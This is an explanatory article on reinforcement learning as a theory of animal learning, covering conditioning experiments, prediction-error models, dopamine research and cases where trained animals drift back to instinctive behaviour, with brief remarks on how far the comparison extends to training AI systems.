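# Reinforcement learning as a model of animal learning, and the limits of the comparison with training AI

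## What reinforcement learning says about animals

Reinforcement learning (RL) means learning by trial and error which actions bring more reward over time. Computer scientists use the name for a family of algorithms that adjust a program's behaviour so that it collects more of a numerical reward. AlphaGo, the first program to beat a world champion at Go, learned partly through RL, and companies use it to help train language models. Psychologists and neuroscientists use the same name for a theory of how animals, including people, learn from the results of what they do. Both the algorithms and the theory grew out of early experiments on animals. Computer scientists put the basic idea from those experiments into mathematical form, and neuroscientists later found cells in monkey brains whose firing resembled a quantity from the mathematics.

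The shared vocabulary can mislead. In an algorithm, a reward is a number that the program uses to update its behaviour, and a designer decides when the program gets it. In an animal experiment, the reward is the food, water or other outcome that the experimenter delivers, usually after restricting the animal's food or water (deprivation) so that it will work for the reward. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, cognitive scientists use the term RL for a kind of behaviour, AI researchers for a class of problems and the algorithms that solve them, and neuroscientists for a particular brain circuit. The entry treats animals' learning from reward as a mixture of processes that goes beyond both the algorithms and the circuit.

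### From puzzle boxes to prediction errors

In the 1890s the American psychologist Edward Thorndike shut cats in "puzzle boxes" that they could open from inside, with food outside. The cats scrabbled about until they happened to work the latch, and over repeated trials they got out faster and faster. Thorndike (1911), in *Animal Intelligence*, described a monkey that had to get into a box to reach a piece of banana. A wire held the door shut and ran to a nail in a hole in the lid. The monkey pulled at the wire, the door and the bars, tipped the box over, played with the nail, and got the banana after 36 minutes. The second time it took 2 minutes and 20 seconds. Over further trials it gradually dropped the useless acts, and eventually it went straight to the nail.

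Thorndike saw no reasoning in this. He thought pleasure had "stamped in" the successful act and its absence had stamped out the rest. Under his law of effect, when an animal makes several responses to a situation, those closely followed by satisfaction become more firmly connected with that situation and more likely to recur, while discomfort weakens the connection. The greater the satisfaction or discomfort, the larger the change. Thorndike distinguished this effect from that of practice. For example, an animal's natural responses to a situation might run 1, 1, 1, 3, 1, 1, 4, 1, 1, 2, where only response 2 works. If repetition alone built habits, the animal would learn response 1, which it makes far more often. Instead, animals end up making response 2 straight away.

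RL inherited trial and error and selection by consequences from the law of effect, but not expectation, because Thorndike's theory had no place for it. Hearst explains in a commentary on the work that, in Thorndike's account, animals formed only bonds between situations and responses. They did not come to "expect" anything, but came to feel like doing a certain thing in a certain place.

The idea that animals learn to expect outcomes came from another line of research. The Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov sounded a bell before feeding dogs, and the dogs came to salivate at the bell. In this kind of learning, called Pavlovian conditioning, the animal learns that a cue predicts an outcome, which arrives whatever the animal does. In instrumental conditioning, also called operant conditioning, the outcome depends on the animal's action, as it did for Thorndike's cats. In the following decades,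 B. F. Skinner made instrumental conditioning a laboratory science and taught pigeons and other animals elaborate tasks using only rewards. Behaviourists of that period tended to believe that trial and error could train any behaviour.

In the late 1960s the psychologist Leon Kamin found that in Pavlovian conditioning an animal can repeatedly meet a cue and a reward together and learn nothing about the cue. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) describes the standard case. A rat first learns that a light predicts food. Then the light comes on together with a sound, and food always follows the pair. When the experimenter later tests the sound alone, the rat behaves as if the sound predicted nothing. Psychologists call this blocking, and it rules out any theory in which pairing a cue with food is enough for learning.

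In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a rule that accounts for it. The animal holds a value, V, for each cue, meaning a learned estimate of how much reward will follow. After each trial the value changes like this:

V becomes V + α(r − V)

Here r is the reward the animal received, and r − V is the prediction error, the difference between that reward and the one it expected. The learning rate α (alpha) is the fraction of the error added to the stored value. With α = 0.1, a reward of 1 and a new cue, V rises from 0 to 0.1 on the first trial. The error on the second trial is only 0.9, so V rises to 0.19, and on the third it reaches 0.271. Each trial reduces the remaining error by a tenth, so V is about 0.65 after ten trials. If the food then stops, r is 0, the error becomes negative and V falls to about 0.59 on the next trial. This decline models extinction, the fading of a learned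 response when reward no longer follows.

Blocking follows if we also assume that the animal's prediction is the sum of the values of all the cues present. If training has already brought the light to a value of 1, the prediction when light and sound appear together is 1 + 0 = 1. The food is worth 1, so the error is 0 and the sound gains no value, however many times the trial repeats. A rat that has never met either cue starts with a prediction of 0 and an error of 1, so both cues gain value, and if they are equally noticeable, each ends at about 0.5. Under the same rule, blocking can be partial. If the experimenter trains the light alone for only ten trials, its value reaches 0.65. The two cues then share the remaining 0.35 when they appear together, and the sound ends near 0.17.

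Prediction error is only one possible explanation of blocking. Pearce and Hall (1980) divided the theories into two families. In one, which includes Kamin's own account and the Rescorla-Wagner rule, a reward that the animal already expects no longer produces learning. In the other, the animal stops learning about the redundant cue, roughly because it stops paying attention to it. Blocking alone does not show which is right. The Rescorla-Wagner rule was short and easy to calculate with, and it came to be used well beyond animal learning. *The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model* (Siegel and Allan, 1996) reports applications in social psychology, human judgments of correlation and colour after-effects.

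### Learning from the next prediction

The Rescorla-Wagner rule counts trials and ignores what happens within them. It has nothing to say about when, after the light comes on, the food will arrive, and it allows only a real reward to teach. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, two computer scientists who took an interest in animal experiments, removed both limits in the 1980s with temporal-difference (TD) learning. A TD learner does not wait for the reward before it corrects itself. At each moment it compares its present prediction with what it has just received plus its next prediction:

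error = r + γV(next) − V(now)

The discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The learner adds a fraction α of the error to V(now), as before. If γ is 0, the next prediction drops out, leaving the Rescorla-Wagner error.

A small example shows what the extra term does. A light comes on, one step of waiting follows, and then juice worth 1 arrives. Let α be 0.1 and γ be 0.9. On the first trial every value is 0, so the only error comes at the juice, and the value of the waiting step rises to 0.1. On the second trial the move from light to waiting produces an error of 0.9 × 0.1 − 0 = 0.09 before any juice arrives, and the value of the light rises to 0.009. In this way, the prediction spreads to earlier steps. After long training the waiting step has a value of 1 and the light has a value of 0.9. The juice now produces no error, since 1 + 0 − 1 = 0,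 but the light produces an error of 0.9 × 0.9 − 0 = 0.81 because nothing beforehand predicted when it would come on. If the juice fails to arrive, the error at that moment is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018) compares this model with the conditioning literature. One success is second-order conditioning, in which animals that have learned that a tone predicts food also respond to a light that predicts only the tone. A TD learner does the same, because the tone's value enters the error just as food would. In the model, the light's value rises and then falls, because the tone loses its value when no food follows it. Experimenters see the same rise and fall in animals.

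A more impressive success concerns blocking, where the model predicted an effect before anyone had observed it. Sutton and Barto's equations implied that blocking should reverse if the added cue started earlier than the cue the animal already knew, with the new cue gaining value and the old one losing the value it had. Kehoe, Schreurs and Graham tested this in rabbits in 1987, measuring the movement of the third eyelid, and found the predicted reversal. Sutton and Barto still call the model "far from being a perfect model". Its predictions depend heavily on how the brain is assumed to represent a cue as time passes. If the cue has one constant internal signal, the predicted reward stays flat until food arrives, so the model cannot reproduce the way many animals' responses build up towards the expected moment. It can do so if the cue sets off a succession of internal signals, each with its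 own weight. Because the modeller chooses the representation, a good fit is partly due to that choice.

Prediction is only half of what an animal needs, since it also has to act. Schultz and colleagues give the example of a rat in a maze that takes a wrong turn and discovers the mistake many steps later, at a dead end. Which of its turns was to blame? TD errors help here, because a bad turn lowers the prediction at once and the rat need not wait for the dead end. In Q-learning, a widely used algorithm of this type, the learner stores a value Q for each action in each situation and updates the one it has just used:

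Q(now, action) becomes Q(now, action) + α[r + γ × (highest Q available next) − Q(now, action)]

A rule that turns such values into behaviour is a policy. More generally, a policy gives the probability of each action in each situation, and it can be innate or learned. One policy is to always take the action with the highest Q, but this works poorly early on because the learner never finds out whether other actions are better. Most algorithms therefore include some exploration, which means sometimes trying those other actions.

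### Stored values and learned models

TD learning and Q-learning, as described so far, are model-free. The learner stores a single number that sums up past reward and acts on it, without predicting what will happen next. In model-based RL, the learner also has a model, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) defines as a rule for how one situation leads to another, together with the reward that each step brings. To choose an action, the learner uses the model to predict where each one would lead and evaluates the result.

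A commuter drives over a bridge every morning, and years of quick journeys have given the turn towards it a high value. One morning the radio reports that the bridge is closed. A purely model-free commuter would still take the turn, sit in the queue, and lower the turn's value a little, and might need several bad mornings to change route. A model-based commuter would combine the news with knowledge of the roads and take the tunnel that same day, without first experiencing a delay.

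A model-based learner must think ahead at every choice, which takes effort, but it can change its behaviour before any new reward or disappointment arrives. Experimenters can test for this by changing what an outcome is worth, or where an action leads, without letting the animal experience the action and its new outcome together, and then watching what the animal does first. Edward Tolman argued in 1948 that rats in mazes build something like a map, which they can use to reach a reward sooner. Many researchers now equate model-free learning with habit and model-based learning with deliberate, goal-directed choice, though the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports growing evidence that this pairing is too simple.

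### Dopamine in monkeys and rats

Recordings from monkeys made RL the leading account of reward learning in neuroscience. Wolfram Schultz recorded from single dopamine neurons, which release the chemical dopamine to influence other neurons, while monkeys worked for juice. These neurons sit in the midbrain and send long fibres to regions involved in motivation and action, including the striatum. Researchers already connected them with reward because cocaine and amphetamine prolong dopamine's effects, and because rats will press a bar to stimulate these pathways electrically, often choosing this over food. Peter Dayan and Read Montague, theorists who knew the TD algorithm, wrote a paper with Terrence Sejnowski linking it to dopamine. The paper was rejected seven times before it appeared in 1996, according to the Cognitive Neuroscience Society.

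In the task that Schultz and colleagues describe, a small light came on and the monkey had to touch a lever to get a drop of fruit juice. Before the monkey had learned this, most dopamine neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days of training, the monkey reached for the lever as soon as the light appeared. The burst now came at the light, and the juice no longer produced one. On trials where the monkey made a mistake and no juice came, the neurons' firing fell markedly below its normal rate when the juice should have arrived. This firing matches the errors in the worked example above, which are positive at an unexpected reward, positive at the cue and zero at the reward once the cue predicts it, and negative when a predicted reward fails to appear.

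The dip is the most informative of these observations. It came more than a second after the light, when nothing in the room changed, so it must reflect the monkey's prediction of when the juice was due. In another experiment, the burst at the juice returned when a fully predicted drop arrived half a second early or late. These neurons therefore do not simply signal juice or pleasure.

Schultz and colleagues also reported that the neurons responded in much the same way to a morsel of apple and to juice, and hardly at all to unpleasant events such as a puff of air on the hand. Their signal is a single number that indicates whether an event was better or worse than expected, but not what the event was. Schultz and colleagues noted that an animal learning from that number alone might learn to approach food when it was thirsty. Other parts of the brain must therefore supply the details. The model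 also needed the chain of internal time signals that Sutton and Barto's simulations use, and in 1997 almost nothing was known about how the brain might produce one.

Recordings of this kind show that dopamine firing correlates with prediction error, but not that it causes learning. Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013) used blocking to test whether it does in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*. They gave rats a gene that makes dopamine neurons fire in response to laser light, and implanted an optical fibre in the midbrain. The rats first learned over about two weeks that a sound meant sugar water at a port in the wall. For four more days, a flashing light accompanied the sound. The sound already predicted the sugar water, so blocking should have kept the rats from learning about the light. In one group, however, the experimenters fired the laser for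 one second each time the sugar water arrived, to imitate the burst of dopamine firing that follows an unexpected reward.

The next day the light came on without sugar water or the laser. On the first presentation the stimulated rats spent more time at the port than either of two comparison groups, one that had received the laser between trials and one that lacked the gene. The artificial error had apparently produced learning that would not have happened without it, because there was no natural error. The effect was not large, and over all three test presentations the difference between the groups fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). A second experiment gave stronger evidence. Steinberg and colleagues withheld the sugar water and stimulated the neurons when it was due, and the rats kept visiting the port more than the comparison groups did, even a day later without the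 laser. To check whether the laser simply made sugar water more attractive, the researchers paired the laser with one of two flavours that the rats liked equally. The rats did not come to prefer that flavour.

Both experiments support the idea that a prediction error acts as a teaching signal, but they are less clear evidence for a particular algorithm. Blocking and extinction follow from the Rescorla-Wagner rule as well as from TD learning, and neither test could show whether the rats had learned only that the light was valuable or that it meant sugar water in particular. Later work also suggests that the signal is not uniform. A team from Geneva, Harvard and McGill found that different dopamine neurons in mice discount the future at different rates, some over seconds and others over much longer periods, as Neuroscience News reported in *Brain's Reward Center Tracks Not Just What, But When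 Rewards Arrive*. Some researchers dispute the TD account of dopamine more fundamentally, partly because of how the timing and size of rewards affect learning in mice.

### Three separate claims

People who call RL a good model of animal learning may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

The most modest claim is that RL describes the problem animals face. An animal in some situation does something, gets or fails to get something it needs, and ends up in a new situation. It does well to the extent that it collects more of what it needs over time. This implies nothing about what goes on in the animal's head, and a spider that spins its web by pure instinct could be solving such a problem with a policy it inherited. The claim can become impossible to refute, because a theorist can invent a reward that is maximised by whatever an animal does.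 It is testable only if someone names the reward beforehand, on independent grounds, such as food for a hungry animal. An animal that keeps losing food after ample opportunity to learn how to get it would then be evidence against the claim. A theorist may respond by adding another reward or by redefining the animal's situations and actions. That may be right, but if the description needs a new reward for every new result, it no longer explains anything.

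A stronger claim is that brains run an RL algorithm, storing something like values and correcting them with something like prediction errors. Schultz (2015), in *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals*, writes that neuronal error signals "implement basic constructs of reinforcement learning theory". This claim is easier to test, provided that the algorithm is specified. If an animal changes its choice as soon as its needs change, before it has experienced the consequences, that is evidence against model-free RL but not against model-based RL. Learning that does not follow the size of the prediction error, or that stays the same when experimenters alter the supposed error signal, would be stronger evidence against RL algorithms in general. Researchers may also attribute behaviour to RL when it comes from another kind of memory. People can remember for a few seconds which choice was rewarded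 last time, and an RL model with an adjustable learning rate may fit the resulting choices quite well.

A model can therefore fit an animal's behaviour well without being the algorithm the animal uses. In *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations*, Pan-Vazquez, Zimmerman and colleagues (2025) had mice turn a wheel left or right. One direction usually earned a burst of dopamine stimulation, and the better direction switched without warning. Q-learning described the choices well, with an average learning rate of 0.24, but so did algorithms that adjust a policy directly, and the choices weren't enough to tell which kind the mice used. The mice were also working for a sound that accompanied the stimulation, not for the stimulation itself. Dopamine had made the sound valuable, and the sound then reinforced the action, which is a less direct route than Thorndike's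 stamping in.

The remaining claim is that training an AI resembles training an animal. Schultz and colleagues made a careful version of it in 1997, when they wrote that engineered systems face the same challenges as animals, except that design goals determine what counts as reward and punishment. That exception matters because an animal brings hunger, thirst and inherited behaviour to its training, which the trainer can use but did not choose. Two learners with the same update rule could still respond differently to the same training if they started from different policies or if different things counted as reward for them. So even conclusive proof that brains run TD learning would not establish the resemblance. Testing it requires comparing the two kinds of training. If a procedure reliably changes animals in one way and AI systems in another, or if its effect on animals depends on a need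 or an instinct that the AI system lacks, the resemblance fails for that procedure. If someone uses an animal result to predict what an AI system will do, and the prediction holds for the same reason in both, that is some evidence for the resemblance.

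## Trained raccoons, pigs and pigeons that fell back on instinct

Keller and Marian Breland, former graduate students of Skinner, trained animals for a living. According to CattleDog Publishing, they opened a company called Animal Behavior Enterprises in 1947 to show that laboratory methods could train animals with less punishment. By 1961 they had trained more than 6,000 animals of 38 species, including reindeer, cockatoos and whales, for zoos, department stores, fairs and television commercials. Most of this work succeeded, but in *The Misbehavior of Organisms*, Breland and Breland (1961) described a kind of failure they had met repeatedly.

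The Brelands tried to train a tame raccoon with a good appetite to put money in a piggy bank for a display. They first gave it food for picking up a single coin, which it learned easily. Then they brought in a metal box and gave food only when the raccoon dropped the coin into it. The raccoon rubbed the coin against the inside of the box, pulled it out again and clutched it for several seconds before letting go and getting its food. When the Brelands finally required two coins, the raccoon spent seconds or even minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box. The rubbing brought no food, yet it got worse over time, and the Brelands gave up on the display.

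The Brelands gave pigs a similar task, carrying large wooden coins to a bank several feet away. They started with one coin close to the bank and worked up to four or five coins for each portion of food. At first a pig ran to a coin, carried it to the bank, dropped it in and ran back for the next. After some weeks or months it slowed down. It still ran eagerly to each coin, but on the way back it dropped the coin, pushed it along the ground with its snout, picked it up, tossed it in the air and dropped it again. Eventually the pig took about ten minutes to move four coins six feet, and it no longer earned enough food in a day. The Brelands suspected that it was not hungry enough, so they made it much hungrier, but the behaviour grew stronger. The same thing happened with one pig after another.

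The Brelands created their "dancing chicken" by accident. They had wanted a chicken to stand on a platform for 12 to 15 seconds before it got food, but more than half of the birds began to scratch at the platform, more persistently when the wait was longer. The Brelands therefore changed the act so that the chicken pulled a rubber loop, which started a four-note tune, then stepped onto a disc and scratched round and round, about twice a second, until the feeder operated 15 seconds later. To spectators, the bird seemed to turn on a jukebox and dance. Once on the disc, the chicken only had to stand there to get food, but it might make over 10,000 scratches in a three-hour working day. The scratching took effort but did not lose the bird any food, because it had to wait out the 15 seconds anyway.

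Other chickens did lose food. They had to peck a plastic capsule off the end of a slide so that it reached a customer. Most learned this quickly, but about a fifth began to drag the capsules back into the cage and pound them on the floor, which earned them no food. Some did this with over half of their capsules. The dragging and pounding usually began once the capsules came rolling down the slide, and rarely while they lay still.

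The Brelands recognised all these acts as ways each species finds or prepares food. Chickens scratch the ground before eating, and they pound seed pods and insects. Pigs root in the soil. A raccoon's rubbing and washing may remove the shell of a crayfish. The Brelands called the pattern instinctive drift and summed it up as "learned behavior drifts toward instinctive behavior".

### Why reward did not correct the behaviour

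Under the law of effect, or an algorithm such as Q-learning, an animal should come to favour the acts that bring food soonest. Suppose food is worth 1 and each second of delay multiplies its value by 0.99. If a raccoon drops its coins at once and eats two seconds later, that action is worth about 0.98, compared with about 0.29 if it rubs the coins for two minutes first. A learner that has experienced both should increasingly drop the coins at once. The pig's behaviour is even harder to explain, because it had carried coins efficiently for weeks and so had already discovered the better action. Random exploration would not produce a detour that grew longer every day.

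A behaviourist could answer that the rooting had been rewarded by accident. In 1948 Skinner proposed that food strengthens whatever an animal is doing when it arrives, even if the act did not cause the food, and called the result superstition. The Brelands allowed that this might explain the dancing chicken. It fits the pig badly, because dropping the coin in the bank came closer in time to the food than rooting did, so the food should have strengthened it more. *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules* describes later experiments that also cast doubt on Skinner's explanation. Researchers trained pigeons to peck for food, then delivered food at similar intervals whatever the birds did. Pecking had come just before food, so accidental reward should have maintained it, but in many of the experiments it fell, often almost to zero.

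Another possible answer, that pigs enjoy rooting and the algorithm should count it as a reward too, doesn't easily explain why hunger made the pigs root more. If they were giving up food for enjoyment, hunger should have made them root less. A theorist could add that hunger also makes rooting more enjoyable, but that would be one more reward added to fit the result.

The Brelands' report is a short paper by professional trainers, with no comparison groups and few counts. They did not report how much hungrier they made the pigs. They nonetheless called the cases "a clear and utter failure of conditioning theory". They blamed three assumptions: that an animal arrives in the laboratory as a blank slate, that differences between species hardly matter, and that any response can be attached about equally well to any stimulus. Experiments on sickness in rats soon cast further doubt on the last assumption.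 The Brelands did not give up conditioning, however, and their company trained more than 15,000 animals over 47 years. Marian Breland said in a 2001 interview with CattleDog Publishing that some behaviourists, at first including Skinner, had misread the paper as a rejection of conditioning.

Laboratory work with rats supports the Brelands on the effect of hunger. *It Takes More Than Fish* (Kuczaj and Xitco, 2002) describes a 1978 experiment by Boakes and colleagues in which rats had to put a metal ball into a slot to get food. The rats pawed and gnawed the ball instead, as they would food, and were more likely to do so the longer they had gone without eating. In 1982 Timberlake, Wahl and King rolled a ball across the floor before each feeding. Some rats had to intercept it to be fed, while others got the food regardless. Both groups handled the ball as if it were food. The second result suggests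 that a ball or coin that reliably comes before food may attract feeding behaviour through Pavlovian conditioning alone, even when no action is rewarded.

### Pigeons that pecked at a light

Brown and Jenkins had found something similar in pigeons in 1968. Experimenters at the time taught pigeons to peck a small disc, or key, by shaping, which means rewarding behaviour that gets closer and closer to the one they want. Brown and Jenkins wanted to know whether pigeons would learn without it. They lit the key briefly and then delivered grain to a feeder below it, whatever the bird had done. Lewon and Domjan (2026), in *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis*, report that 68 of 70 pigeons pecked the key within 160 trials, most of them for the first time between trials 20 and 40. Pigeons did not reliably peck if the grain came before the light or if the two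 were unconnected. The effect became known as autoshaping.

Brown and Jenkins concentrated on the first peck because food can strengthen a peck only after it has happened, so accidental reward cannot explain the first one. Later pecks are harder to interpret because grain often followed them. To remove that reward, Williams and Williams in 1969 lit the key for six seconds and gave grain only if the bird had not pecked. Ten pigeons trained this way from the start all began to peck, and nine persisted. Other birds had previously earned food by pecking. When the rule changed, they pecked slightly less but continued for over 1,000 trials. Psychologists call this negative automaintenance. The method came from work on salivation in which Sheffield withheld food whenever a dog salivated at the signal. One dog, Vicki, kept salivating through 800 such trials.

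The pigeons may have kept pecking because a peck also turned off the light. In normal training the light goes off just as food arrives, so the birds might have learned to find the light going off rewarding. In *The Role Of Positive Conditioned Reinforcement In The Maintenance Of Keypecking*, Schwartz left the light on after a peck, and pigeons still pecked on 50% to 66% of trials. Other researchers found a weaker effect. In one experiment, 7 of 12 pigeons never took up pecking when it cancelled food. Of the 4 peckers tested further, 3 stopped once a peck could no longer turn off the light immediately. The change in the light therefore seems to explain some of the pecking, at least in some birds.

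*The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance* tested the same pigeons on red-key trials, in which a peck cancelled the food, and white-key trials, in which pecking did not affect the food. The birds were sensitive to the penalty but kept pecking. The duration of their pecks may help explain why. Pigeons made short pecks, which resemble their normal feeding movements, and longer ones. Rewarding particular pecks changed how often the birds made long pecks but not how often they made short ones. Two processes may therefore produce what looks like a single action.

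Rats behave similarly with levers. Lewon and Domjan describe an experiment by Peterson and colleagues in which a lit lever came out of the wall for 15 seconds before each reward. The reward came whether or not the rats touched the lever. When it was food, they licked and gnawed the lever. When it was pleasurable electrical stimulation of the brain, they mostly sniffed and pawed it. A rule that only adjusts how often an animal makes each response does not predict that the kind of reward will determine what the rats do to the lever.

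### Cats that greeted the experimenter

Instinctive behavior can also look like successful learning. In the 1930s and 1940s Edwin Guthrie and George Horton studied cats in a puzzle box with a glass front and an upright pole that opened the door when moved. They noticed that a cat tended to escape with nearly the same movement each time, often rubbing its head or flank along the pole. Guthrie took this as evidence for his theory that an animal learns to repeat the last movement it made in a situation. *Cats in a Puzzle Box (1946)*, a page on the site Cinema Cats, describes a film of the work in which a tabby is rubbing the pole to get out by its fifteenth run, and notes that it is hard to tell whether the cat knows that this opens the door.

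In 1979 Bruce Moore and Susan Stuttard offered a simpler explanation. They put cats in a similar box, but moving the pole did not open the door. The cats rubbed the pole in the same way when a person was in view, but not when nobody was there. Domestic cats greet people by rubbing against them, and a cat that cannot reach the person will rub against something nearby. Guthrie and Horton had sat in front of the glass to watch their cats. On this view, the "learned" movement was a greeting to the experimenters that happened to open the door.

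Not every cat does this. When other researchers later watched four cats with a similar rod, only one rubbed it often when the observer was present and stopped when the observer was absent. Another played with the rod but rubbed mostly on the front of the cage, and the other two sat in a back corner. The reanalysis also leaves Thorndike's results largely intact, since a greeting would not explain how his animals came to work their various latches. It does show that experimenters must check whether an animal would have done something anyway before they credit the behaviour to reward.

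### How trainers use instinct

The instincts that troubled learning theorists can be useful to animal trainers. The Brelands turned unwanted scratching into a popular act. In other acts, they designed the equipment to keep instinct from interfering. One of their chickens played a kind of baseball by pulling a loop that swung a bat, and it got food if the ball reached the back fence. A cage kept the chickens away from the ball. When the Brelands removed it to take photographs, well-trained chickens chased the ball all over the field and pecked at it, so the Brelands put the cage back.

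Trainers of marine mammals deliberately use what the animals already do. A stranded dolphin brought in for treatment has probably never eaten dead fish and may starve if it does not learn to. According to Kuczaj and Xitco, trainers slap a fish on the water, and the dolphin naturally turns towards the sudden noise, investigates and finds the fish. Once the dolphin has started eating, trainers reward it for coming to the slap, which they can then use to call it. *Applied behavior analysis and the zoo* reports that zookeepers have used autoshaping to get penguins to approach a feeding device in their pool. The penguins spent more time in contact with the device and therefore more time swimming.

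The behaviour need not involve food. Trainers taught a young killer whale show routines and health-care procedures for six months using only rubbing, toys and their own company as rewards. The whale was fed at random times outside the sessions, and it learned as quickly as other whales did. This is only one animal, but whales are social, and the trainers relied on an interest in companions and play that it already had.

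Successful animal shows are a biased sample of what reward can teach, because trainers tend to choose actions close to ones the species already uses with food, prey or companions, and drop acts that fail, as the Brelands dropped the raccoon act. The Brelands also had great difficulty teaching many species to vocalise for food, and trouble teaching a cow to kick. A learning rule may look more general than it is if the trainer has already picked a suitable starting point. RL applied to a language model likewise starts from whatever the model learned in its earlier training on text.

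### Adding instinct to the algorithm

Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) proposed that reinforcement works rather like natural selection. One set of principles would explain how a situation produces suitable behaviours before any reinforcement, and another how reinforcement eliminates some of them. They applied the idea to both instinctive drift and autoshaping. The proposal rightly treats instinct as a source of behaviours that reinforcement then selects from, but an RL theorist needs to know how strongly instinct and reinforcement each act when the animal chooses.

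Dayan, Niv and colleagues (2006), in *The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will*, wrote such a model for the pigeons whose pecks cancelled their food. On each trial the bird either withholds its peck, which brings a reward of 1, or pecks, which brings 0. It learns three quantities with the error-correcting rule used in the previous section:

- v, the average reward that follows when the key lights up
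- Q(withhold), the reward that follows withholding
- Q(peck), the reward that follows pecking

An ordinary RL learner would compare the two actions by their advantages, meaning how much better or worse than average each one is. Dayan and colleagues add an innate urge to peck that is equal to v, so the bird feels drawn to the key in proportion to the food it predicts. A weight ω (omega), between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the urge relative to what the bird has learned about its actions:

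score(withhold) = (1 − ω) × [Q(withhold) − v]

score(peck) = (1 − ω) × [Q(peck) − v] + ω × v

The difference between the scores then gives the probability of withholding:

P(withhold) = 1 / (1 + e^(−μ × [score(withhold) − score(peck)]))

Here μ (mu) controls how consistently the bird picks the action with the higher score. Dayan and colleagues set it to 5. When the scores are equal, the bird withholds on half of the trials.

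With no urge (ω = 0), once the bird has learned that withholding is worth 1 and pecking is worth 0, the scores differ by 1 and it withholds on 99.3% of trials. With a weak urge (ω = 0.2), it still withholds on about 95%.

Now suppose ω is 0.8, the bird has learned the values of both actions, and it is getting food on half of the trials, so v = 0.5. Withholding scores 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.1, and pecking scores 0.2 × (0 − 0.5) + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.3. Pecking scores higher even though the bird has learned that it brings no food, and the probability of withholding is about 27%. The bird then gets less food, so v falls and the urge to peck weakens. If v dropped to 0.27, the two scores would be almost equal and the bird would withhold on about 48% of trials, which would raise v again. v settles at about 0.38, where the bird pecks on 62% of trials and loses the food each time.

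That figure falls within the range Schwartz observed, but this is weak support, since Dayan and colleagues chose ω to illustrate the effect and a different value would give a different figure. The model does better on the general pattern. It accounts for birds that keep pecking after they have learned the penalty. It also fits the finding that autoshaping produces reliable pecking sooner than rewarding only the pecks does, because in autoshaping the urge and the task both favour pecking.

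If we assume that hunger raises the value of food, the model also predicts how hunger affects behaviour. Doubling the reward in the example with ω = 0.8 increases pecking from 62% to 66% of trials. With ω = 0.2, the same change makes the bird withhold its peck on almost every trial. The effect reverses at ω = 2/3, where the bird pecks on half of the trials however large the reward is. Greater hunger should therefore worsen misbehaviour when the instinct is strong and improve performance when it is weak. The Brelands' pigs fit the prediction for a strong instinct. A proper test would measure the strength of the instinct in one task and use it to predict the effect of hunger in another.

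Similar conflicts arise when animals move around. Dayan and colleagues cite chicks that could not learn to run away from food in an apparatus where running away was the only way to get it. They also cite Wolfgang Köhler's dogs, which faced food on the far side of a curved fence. Dogs released far enough away ran around the fence and ate, but those released close to it ran straight at the food and failed to reach it. The researchers reproduced this pull in a simulated maze. While the agent was heading for food elsewhere, they turned on a light that had previously signalled food. If ω was large, the light drew the agent in from almost anywhere.

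### Does the model explain the drift?

The researchers specify which action is innate in the model, so explaining why a pig roots and a raccoon rubs requires separate knowledge of how each species feeds. The model also does not derive the value of ω. Dayan and colleagues suggest that ω is normally high because these responses have been tested over a very long period of evolution. Approaching signs of food is usually a good way to get food, and pigs did not evolve with tasks like depositing wooden coins. The claim that RL describes the problem animals face can therefore be defended over the history of a species, although a pig that goes hungry in front of its bank is still doing badly at the task its trainers set.

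The model also does not easily explain why the Brelands' pigs worked well for weeks before they drifted. In the model, the urge grows as the animal learns to expect food, but the learned values of its actions grow over much the same period, so this alone should not make drift start so late. Dayan and colleagues propose that the animal at first plans ahead and can see that rooting will delay its food. With practice, control passes to habit, which relies on stored values and does not take the delay into account, so instinct competes more successfully. They suggested testing this by damaging brain areas that favour one kind of control or the other. Their simulations did not include the shift from planning to habit, so their account of the late onset remains a hypothesis.

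The model makes predictions, however, so it does more than redescribe the behaviour. An urge tied to predicted food should appear even when no action is required, as it did in Timberlake's rats. It should also weaken when the cue stops predicting food, and it should help or hinder depending on the task. An account that merely added a reward for rooting would imply none of this. If the model is right, an animal's behaviour cannot be predicted from the reward and a general learning rule alone.

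### Rats that approach the lever and rats that approach the food

The behaviour a cue draws out can depend on the cue and on the individual animal. Lewon and Domjan describe an experiment by Cleland and Davey in which rats approached a light that signalled food but went to the food cup when the signal was a clicking sound. Approaching the signal is called sign-tracking, and approaching the place where food will arrive is called goal-tracking. The raccoon with its coins was an extreme sign-tracker. When the signal is a lever, some rats mostly go to the lever and others mostly to the cup, even though they all get the same food at the same time.

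In 2011 Shelly Flagel and colleagues used this difference to test what dopamine does. They used two lines of rats bred for how actively they explored a new place. One line mostly sign-tracked and the other mostly goal-tracked. A lever came out for eight seconds and a food pellet followed, whatever the rat did. Both lines learned their own response at a similar rate. The researchers measured dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum. In the sign-trackers, release at the lever grew and release at the food shrank, as the prediction-error theory predicts. The goal-trackers did not show this shift, though they too had learned that the lever meant food.

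Flagel and colleagues then trained rats while a drug blocked their dopamine receptors, and later tested them without the drug. The sign-tracking line had failed to learn its usual response, but the goal-tracking line had learned to go to the cup. Dopamine therefore seemed necessary for making the lever attractive, but not for learning what the lever predicted. The stimulation experiments of Steinberg and colleagues showed that a dopamine signal can be enough to cause learning, but they don't show that every kind of learning about reward needs one.

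Saunders and Robinson reported in 2012 that dopamine also affects behaviour that a rat has already learned. They injected a dopamine blocker into the nucleus accumbens of trained rats. Sign-tracking fell from the first appearance of the lever, before the rats could have learned anything new, while goal-tracking was much less affected. If dopamine were only a teaching signal, blocking it would not have had this immediate effect.

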